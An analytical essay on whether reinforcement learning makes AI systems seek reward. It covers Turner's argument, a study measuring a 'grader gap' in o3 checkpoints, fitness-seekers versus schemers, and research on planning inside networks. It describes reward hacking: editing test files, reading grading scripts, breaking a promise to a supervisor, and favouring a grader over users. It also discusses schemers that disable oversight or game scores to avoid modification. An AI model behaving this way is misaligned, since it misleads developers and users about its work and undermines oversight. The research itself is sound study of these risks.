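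The argument also depends on how varied the training is. Running to the right accompanies reward in CoinRun but is useless for fixing software or solving equations. When a model trains on thousands of tasks, doing whatever the grader checks is one of the few things that accompany reward in all of them. Turner wrote in 2022 that if an agent learned both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, while each task would strengthen the skills specific to it only in a narrow range of situations. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

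### The comparison with evolution

Turner offers evolution as a counterexample to the argument from selection. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. But humans do not generally try to maximise this, and many use contraception. So selecting for something does not always produce agents that pursue it.

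One counterexample can refute a general rule, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is for AI. Early humans could not have pursued genetic fitness as a goal, because they had no concept of a gene, but a language model learns about reward functions and unit tests from text before reinforcement learning begins. Another difference is that natural selection changed genomes, which build brains that then learn over a lifetime, while gradient descent changes the network's parameters directly.

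Humans may also provide more direct evidence about reward, if their brains learn by something like reinforcement learning. Turner grants that some people value reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent agents to have similar but weaker, secondary motives. But he also thinks, in a footnote, that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This sounds like the choice that defines a reward optimiser. Turner doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal. If he is right, the conflict disappears, but what people enjoy is then little evidence of whether they pursue reward.

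### Systems that plan for reward

The case against Turner is stronger for systems that plan. AlphaZero's tree search looks for moves that lead to a win, which is what training rewarded. Critics point out that with enough search, such a program would reach the ends of games and work from their true results, correcting any errors in the network's estimates. Game programs of this type will sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. On this view, the network stores results from earlier searches, and adding it does not change what the program computes.

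Turner answers that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned estimate of how good a position is. The estimate may track something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He agrees that the program would pursue reward if most of its strength came from searching over the reward itself.

The critics are right about chess if search is unlimited, but the two sides partly mean different things by "reward". The reward function assigns a value of 1 to a win, while the reward signal is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. AlphaZero searches for positions that score highly under the reward function. It cannot plan to tamper with the signal, because its model of the world contains only a board and pieces.

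A robot that plans using a model of the world that includes the reward button would behave differently. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward per minute by putting rubbish in the bin, but could earn 60 by pressing the button itself. If it ranks plans by predicted reward and predicts correctly, it will press the button even if it has never done so before. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by construction, would also seize control of its reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that produces something like AIXI as systems become more intelligent.

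Developers mostly train language models with variants of policy gradient methods, which his argument covers. But a network can learn to plan without a separate planner, so the training method alone doesn't rule out a system that searches for reward.

Some critics argue that researchers keep the training methods that earn high rewards and abandon the others, so the field as a whole is trying to build systems that maximise reward, even if no single update does so. This makes high-scoring systems more likely. However, it is another form of selection for reward, so it also selects for whatever accompanies reward and does not determine a system's motive.

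### Specification gaming and reward optimisation

Language models have since become known for "reward hacking", and some people took this as evidence that Turner was wrong. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. In specification gaming, a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) but cannot calculate any others.

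Turner thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This fits his prediction, but it is weak evidence about whether the models pursued reward. A model that pursued reward might also leave the function alone because it missed the opportunity or predicted that it would be caught.

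A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. When a model writes that some action will bring more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what its training text says about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner's original argument was only about whether models want reward for its own sake.

In 2022 he argued that reward strengthens the calculations that led to it, and that other goals would form first because none of these calculations would concern reward early in training. He has since withdrawn this argument because it overlooked that language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about reward can therefore occur from the first update, and training will strengthen it if it leads to high scores. He also now thinks that models may imitate stories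 in which clever AIs chase reward, and that developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward if they wanted to.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to describe a system that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks.
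- This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, rather than from instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximise reward.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A further prediction requires evidence that the system is not just acting out stereotypes about misaligned AI. One way to get that evidence would be to replicate the result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

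The third condition goes beyond Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, which concerned only choices. A model that always chose reward over completing its task but never tampered with anything would meet that definition, yet it would not count against his prediction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a more direct test of motives in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever judges the model's outputs, during training or afterwards. A model that earns high reward is not necessarily a reward-seeker. For instance, the paper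 excludes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, because the agent had no awareness of being graded.

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They could not rely on simply describing the grader in the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a description as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

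They therefore trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if certain claims were true. Most of the claims concerned three features of Python coding style, which were whether a program builds a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop, which type of quotation marks it uses, and how it handles errors. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might simply have imitated that AI.

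Changing beliefs about one party at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users want that style too.

The solution was to set two parties against each other in two copies of the same model. In the first copy, the documents say that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops. In the second copy, they say the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

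grader gap = R(G: f, D: not f) − R(G: not f, D: f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader, and D is the opposing party. R is the share of outputs with the feature, given what each party supposedly prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users equally strongly would have a gap of −70, and one that ignored both parties a gap of 0.

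Højmark and colleagues convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), when averaging over several features and tests. Percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100 per cent, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 95 to 98 per cent are both increases of about 1 in log-odds.

### Validation and results

The measure is useful only if it can identify whom a model is trying to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues first tested it on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing model, for instance, favoured the grader over the user by 81 points on comprehensions. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers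 attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. These models had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to seek reward less strongly. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models seem to have learned more than how to edit them.

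The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three features, six pairs drawn from four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions of preference. They evaluated these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

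On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent.

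This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, although it comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that adequately accounted for the growth. They go slightly too far in saying that differences between the documents about each party cannot explain changes from one checkpoint to the next. The documents about the grader mention training environments and pass rates, and a model that has spent longer in such environments might recall them more readily during a coding task. Its behaviour would then change partly because it recalls the grader more often, even if earlier checkpoints would also have sided with the grader whenever they recalled it.

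A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one, because it could mean either that a model does not seek reward or just that the documents had little effect. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable, and the models did not always recall the invented facts during a task. Future models may also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

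### Whether the result meets Turner's conditions

The experiment does not meet Turner's conditions, although it comes close to meeting the second. The grader gap grew during an ordinary reinforcement learning run, and the later training on documents changed the model's beliefs without showing it how to act on them.

The first condition requires the model to choose between getting the reward and completing the task, and the main tests did not offer that choice. A program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, and in the test with the promise, the model got the reward by completing the task. Another transcript is closer to what Turner had in mind. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, however,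 so it may not be typical. Across their targeted tests of this kind, two o3 checkpoints directed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, well below Turner's 70 per cent.

The main experiment did not measure tampering, the third condition. In other tests, o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of samples. Doing so may help a model game a task, but it does not change the reward signal.

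Turner can therefore keep his prediction, but it rules out less than it seems to. If a model always did what it thought its grader wanted, even against the wishes of its users and developers, but never touched the reward function, the prediction would still hold and the developers would still have a serious problem. The optimisation description would also be partly right about such a model, because it would be pursuing something close to its training objective. However, its target would vary with the grader. In that respect it would be less like Deep Blue, which had a single formula for chess positions, than like AIXI, which always pursues reward but can find it in any environment.

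The grader gap also cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or for some other end. A model might, for example, satisfy the grader to avoid being modified, because low scores lead to further training. Both kinds of model would change their coding style when their beliefs about the grader changed, so they would have the same gap. But they could behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

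Turner's point that reward need not be an input to the policy leaves open whether the network represents reward anyway. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation affects what the model does, but does not show that pleasing the grader is its main goal.

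### Which motives training favours

If several motives lead to equally high scores, something other than the score must determine which one a network acquires, just as implicit bias determines which parameter settings training reaches when several have equal loss. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motives are likely. A follow-up note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains it as a causal diagram that starts with a cognitive pattern, a tendency in the network that influences its actions. An action may pass a test, passing may lead to reward, and the reward may strengthen the pattern, which then influences the deployed system. Patterns that cause their own selection in this way are more likely to survive training.

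Three kinds of motive do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed system for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that score well in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

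In the ideal case, a reward-seeker, a kludge and a schemer behave identically during training and differ only later. When circumstances changed, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, while a kludge would probably continue with habits that no longer worked. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had enough power.

The experiment with the two copies gives some evidence against a pure kludge, at least for the late o3 checkpoint on coding tasks. A model that had only learned to always skip difficult tests would do so whatever it believed about its grader, whereas a schemer and a reward-seeker would both change their behaviour if those beliefs changed.

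Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer has to work out that high scores serve its long-term goal, and be ready to stop pursuing them when they don't. If training never requires it to stop, the reasoning behind that readiness may disappear, leaving a model that simply pursues high scores. This is plausible but speculative, because nobody has shown that the implicit bias of large networks removes such reasoning, and a model might need the same ability to plan ahead for its ordinary tasks.

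The essay also distinguishes types of fitness-seeker. One type pursues the most reward over an episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another pursues the highest return for each action, which is the discounted total of rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and 1.05 at the next step. The first type waits for the larger reward. The second takes the reward of 1, because the later reward adds only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 to the current action's return. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is common for language models, the two types behave identically.

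A third type pursues influence over the deployed system and would give up reward to get it. Redwood Research suggests a test that might distinguish it from the first. Developers could honestly offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer. A model that pursues reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers would then refuse to deploy it, whereas a model that aims to be deployed would not. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it could become misleading if developers trained models on its results, because they might remove the reward-seekers they can detect and end up with models that seek influence more patiently.

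The behavioural selection model leaves out some possible sources of motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that a system might change its aims by reflecting on them, and that this could matter more than anything in the model's diagram. It compares AI systems with people, many of whose motives come from culture rather than natural selection. If deployed systems gain longer memories and communicate more with each other, their motives could also change after training.

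It is also unclear what a model that pursues reward on the current episode would do when no reward is available. It might behave as if it were still in training, since it cannot rule out that it is. Developers could also continue to train it during use, so that reward would always be available.

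## Whether language models have an objective of their own

A model that does whatever its grader rewards has learned that aim during reinforcement learning. Before this stage, developers train a language model only to predict text, and it is much less clear what objective it could have then. Evidence of an objective could come from what the text-prediction training rewards, from the calculations inside the network, or from consistent choices the model makes between outcomes.

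### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position, called the cross-entropy, is

ℓ = −ln p(the token that really comes next)

Training lowers the average of this loss over a very large collection of text. Suppose a document reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "is", the loss on that word is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with 0.01, 4.61.

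The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, not when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token. Suppose "I would like a cup of" continues with "tea" in 70 per cent of documents and with "coffee" in 30 per cent. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39.

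Prediction training does not reward a language model for making text more predictable. A model that aimed to predict accurately could write nothing but "ha ha ha", which is very easy to continue, just as a person with that aim might try to make the world more predictable. But the training documents are fixed, and the next token comes from the document whatever the model predicted for the previous one. If the model assigns high probability to "ha" in the middle of a recipe, the recipe continues as before and the loss goes up. A prediction therefore cannot lower later losses by changing the text. In REINFORCE, by contrast, the policy's actions affect which rewards follow, so training can strengthen an action because of its later effects.

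Prediction training rewards one kind of looking ahead. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them at later positions. Training adjusts the calculations that produce these results partly to reduce the losses at those later positions. A model can therefore learn to prepare for a prediction several tokens in advance, even though it cannot influence what the document will contain.

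A predictor could still develop an aim that the loss doesn't directly reward. Hanada notes that even training on next-word prediction could produce an optimiser with an objective of its own.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* raises a different objection, that models influence text in the long run. Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula, and people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. Developers then train the next model on those papers and blogs, which strengthens the calculation that produced the explanation, if the new model has it too. Over several rounds, training may favour calculations that have made the world's text more like their own output. This is a good reason to study the whole cycle as well as a single training run. However, the cycle selects for explanations that spread, and a model can produce these without comparing the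 effects of different explanations.

### Models and the characters they write

A model trained on human writing has to predict people who have goals. The simulator account, from the pseudonymous writer janus, therefore distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern how an animal hunts but do not share the animal's aim. In a story about a detective and a thief, the same network writes both parts and can produce an ending in which either wins. A character may pursue a plan for many pages and then disappear because the scene changes.

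On this account, a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own. Given the record of a chess game between two beginners, it should predict blunders even if it could find better moves. An observer who took these moves as the model's own attempt to win would misjudge both its objective and its skill.

One could instead describe the model as an agent whose only goal is to play its roles well. Defenders of the simulator account reply that such an agent would have reasons to make its roles easier, improve itself and resist being switched off, and that prediction training rewards none of this. They are right that an agent behind the roles is an extra hypothesis. But their argument is about what to expect from the training, and it doesn't rule out such an agent in a particular network.

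*Janus Simulators*, an essay about the simulator account, applies it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained further on people's ratings of its answers. The essay presents a reading in which the model is still a simulator, now playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, rather than a system that itself pursues helpfulness. A prompt that sets a different scene could replace such a character, whereas an aim of the network as a whole should survive the change.

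The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model gives the second reading some support, since the reference model is usually a predictor or close to one. But reinforcement learning removes the main reason to think a predictor will not steer, because the model learns from the consequences of text it wrote itself.

Critics complain that the simulator account explains very little. If a chatbot gives a strange answer, saying that it was simulating a character who would give that answer does little to explain it. The word "simulate" can also suggest that the network contains a working copy of a person, when we may know only that it can keep up a consistent voice. This is a fair objection to loose uses of the idea, but the account is still useful as a warning against inferring a network's goals from its text. Some researchers have instead looked for goals and plans inside networks.

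### Look-ahead in a chess network

Like AlphaZero, the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network alone had learned to look ahead. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. Developers had trained it to imitate the results of tree searches.

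Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. Each has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. The network calculates a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding a piece, so that the network rated the original solution much lower. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered copy.

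Patching the layer 10 activations at the square where the player's second move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, even the most sensitive other square in each puzzle gave an average cut of only 0.55. A simple classifier, or probe, could also identify the landing square of the second move from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

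This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but it concerns only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Interfering with the player's second move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move in a line, counting both players' moves, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

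Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. In 97 per cent of them, the network's own estimate of the result was better after the winning move than after the move it chose.

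Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They also showed that the training objective did not cause the failures, because the tree search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the winning moves. Their explanation is that cautious habits, which work well in ordinary games, override the result of the look-ahead. They tested this explanation in detail on only one network. If it is right, a network can calculate the move an optimiser would choose but play a different one.

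### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a maze but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game. They counted the agent as planning if it formed sequences of possible actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and let them influence what it did.

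Probes could predict from each square's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

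To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. When they changed the activations to represent the long path, the agent solved the level by that path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random changes of the same size. Changing the represented route of a box in the same way succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

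*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's channels are grids with one activation per square, and some of them each record planned movement in a single direction. Learned rules extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which can spread back along a route and erase it so that another can grow. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

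Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. An earlier study of this kind of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, giving the network extra steps to plan, and that training encourages this.

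The Sokoban agents come closer than the Leela network to the optimisation definition of narrow AI. They play a single game, and while running they compare routes that lead to a desired state of the board. But nobody has found a number inside them that scores complete plans. The aim of covering the targets seems to be encoded in where the routes begin and how they grow. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the agents count as optimisers if the channels that mark the target squares represent this aim explicitly enough.

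It is also uncertain how far the result extends. The network's activations have the same layout as the board, which may make this kind of planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Gradient descent within a prompt

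Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that transformers can do this by running an optimisation algorithm on the examples. They would run it through attention, an operation that compares one position in the text with the others and adds up information from them, giving more weight to closer matches.

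Suppose the prompt contains the inputs 1 and 2 with the answers 2 and 4, and asks for the answer to 3. An ordinary program could fit the model y = w · x by gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. At w = 0, the slope is −(1 · 2 + 2 · 4) = −10, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. A simple attention layer can get the same result without storing w. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, uses the product as a weight for that example's answer, and scales the sum:

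0.1 · (3 · 2 + 6 · 4) = 3

Further layers can carry out further steps, which bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

The paper reports strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn this solution when trained on simple regression problems. The evidence is how closely the trained networks match a construction the researchers had worked out by hand. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the match and argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In the example, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, so a second-order method can move w by 10/5 = 2 in one step and then predict 6.

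On either view, a trained network contains something that can fairly be called an optimiser. But it lowers prediction error on the examples in the prompt, not a loss defined over states of the world, and the error it lowers changes with the prompt. The experiments with simple regression also do not show that a full-sized language model processes ordinary text this way.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to *Time*'s "How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries", the researchers could see words that rhyme with "grab it" inside the network at the line break, before the model began the second line. It then wrote a line leading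 up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit".

A group of researchers objected, in a report on the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic's evidence concerned a single prompt, and they sought to test this more widely. Their method adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations to push it towards a chosen rhyme. The resulting paper, *What's the Plan?*, reports that this can change the rhyme in many models, such as by making the line end in "-ight". It can also change a model's answer to a question. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) is more cautious. It distinguishes between information about a future word that a probe can find in the activations and information that the model uses to choose its words, which activation patching can reveal. Even when a probe found strong evidence of such information,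 the model did not always use it, and whether it did seemed to depend on the model's size and architecture.

The two papers can both be right. If researchers insert a rhyme at the line break and the model ends its line with it, they have shown that the model can use information there, but not that it normally puts a plan there. Patching comes closer to testing whether it does, because it replaces the model's activations with others that the model itself produced.

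Planning a rhyme does not require a goal concerning anything outside the poem. Prediction training rewards this planning because the last word of a couplet is easier to predict if the network has already worked out which words would fit. The aim of finding a rhyme comes from the first line, so it ends with the poem.

Longer plans would be more relevant to the question of objectives. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of a transformer that does depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up and trying another. With k layers, the transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for 5 layers and 129 for 10. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this construction if the training data contain suitable examples of written-out reasoning. So a transformer can learn to search, though the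 result covers only paths through graphs and carefully chosen training data. The paper also cites findings that language models struggle with proofs that branch.

A reasoning model can do some of its searching outside the network, by writing down one approach, rejecting it and trying another. This is a search in the ordinary sense, with the text as its memory. But this does not establish what criterion the model uses to reject an approach, or whether that criterion stays the same from one prompt to the next.

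### Stable preferences over outcomes

One can also ask a model directly what it prefers, rather than look for a search. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function can summarise models' choices across many scenarios, and whether the models rank lotteries by expected utility. It reports that preferences are more coherent in more capable models, and interprets this as the emergence of value systems.

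A common way to fit utilities to inconsistent choices is to assume that a larger difference in utility makes a choice more likely:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

If a model picks A over B in 73 per cent of trials and B over C in 73 per cent, each difference in utility is about 1. The difference between A and C should then be 2, so the model should pick A over C in about 88 per cent of trials. If it picks A over C only half the time, these utilities do not describe its choices. If it ranks lotteries by expected utility, it should also be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C. Random answers are unlikely to be consistent across many such questions. Even with only three outcomes, they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of cases.

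But a language model's answers can be consistent for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. It may favour whichever option comes first, for instance. If an experimenter always lists the outcomes in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first option will have a perfectly consistent utility function that ranks outcomes alphabetically. Asking every question in both orders exposes this, because the model then picks each outcome half the time. Wording is harder to control for, since there are many ways to describe an outcome and none is neutral. If a ranking changes when "saves ten lives" becomes "lets ten people survive", the model is ranking descriptions rather than outcomes.

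Even if the ranking stays the same under every change of wording, it might belong to a character the model is simulating. A good predictor of a consistent person's answers will give consistent answers, and more capable models should be better at this, so the trend that *Utility Engineering* reports is compatible with the simulator account. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in the middle of a story, a legal brief and a conversation in another language. Preferences that appeared in all three would be harder to attribute to the default assistant.

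Ranking outcomes also differs from trying to bring them about. A model can rank cities by population with perfect consistency without wanting any of them to grow. The paper's question is whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions, and only decisions can settle that. A better test would give an agent two equally good ways to finish a task, one of which also leads to an outcome it has ranked highly. If the agent chose that one more often, and switched when the experimenter swapped the side effects, the ranking would have passed the test Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents.

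### Goals that come with the prompt

Many agents in 2026 get their goal from a prompt. Suppose a user asks one to repair a program that fails some of its tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and repeats. The number of failing tests is a function of the program's state, and the agent lowers it. If a colleague accidentally undoes a repair, the next test run will show the failure and the agent can fix it again. The prompt, the model, the tools and the program therefore form an optimising system under Flint's definition, at least while the loop runs.

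The model may be a fairly unreliable part of this system. Hägele and colleagues found that models become more inconsistent over longer runs, which might make them poor at holding to any goal, right or wrong. Tools can make up for some of this. If each attempt at a repair has an independent 0.3 probability of working, and the tests reliably detect success, ten attempts are enough in 97 per cent of cases. Without the loop and the tests, the same model would make one attempt and fail 70 per cent of the time, so most of the persistence in this example comes from them.

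The next user may ask the same model to plan a conference or reduce an electricity bill, which changes the function over states completely without changing any parameter. One could say the system still has a single fixed function, which takes the prompt and the state as input and measures how well the state satisfies the prompt. A thermostat has a function of this type, because it reduces the difference between the room's temperature and the setting on its dial. But a prompt usually lacks the exact meaning of a dial setting. If we decide what satisfies a prompt by looking at what the agent does, every agent will have a perfect score, which is the same problem we had with the twitching robot. The function is informative only if something other than the agent's behaviour defines it, such as the tests or the user's judgement.

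Deleting the tests would also reduce failures to zero, and whether the agent does so depends largely on what it learned in training. The model therefore helps determine what the system optimises, even if it carries no goal from one task to the next.

We could look for a model's own objective in what stays the same when the prompts change. The tendency of OpenAI's o3 to favour what its grader rewards is a possible example, since it appeared in many coding tasks that did not ask for it. But a model may also write polite English in every task, and this is a habit of style unless the model changes its other actions in order to stay polite. Politeness would start to look like a goal if the model chose a slower way of doing a task to avoid a rude reply, or rewrote a tool's output to make it courteous when nobody would read it.
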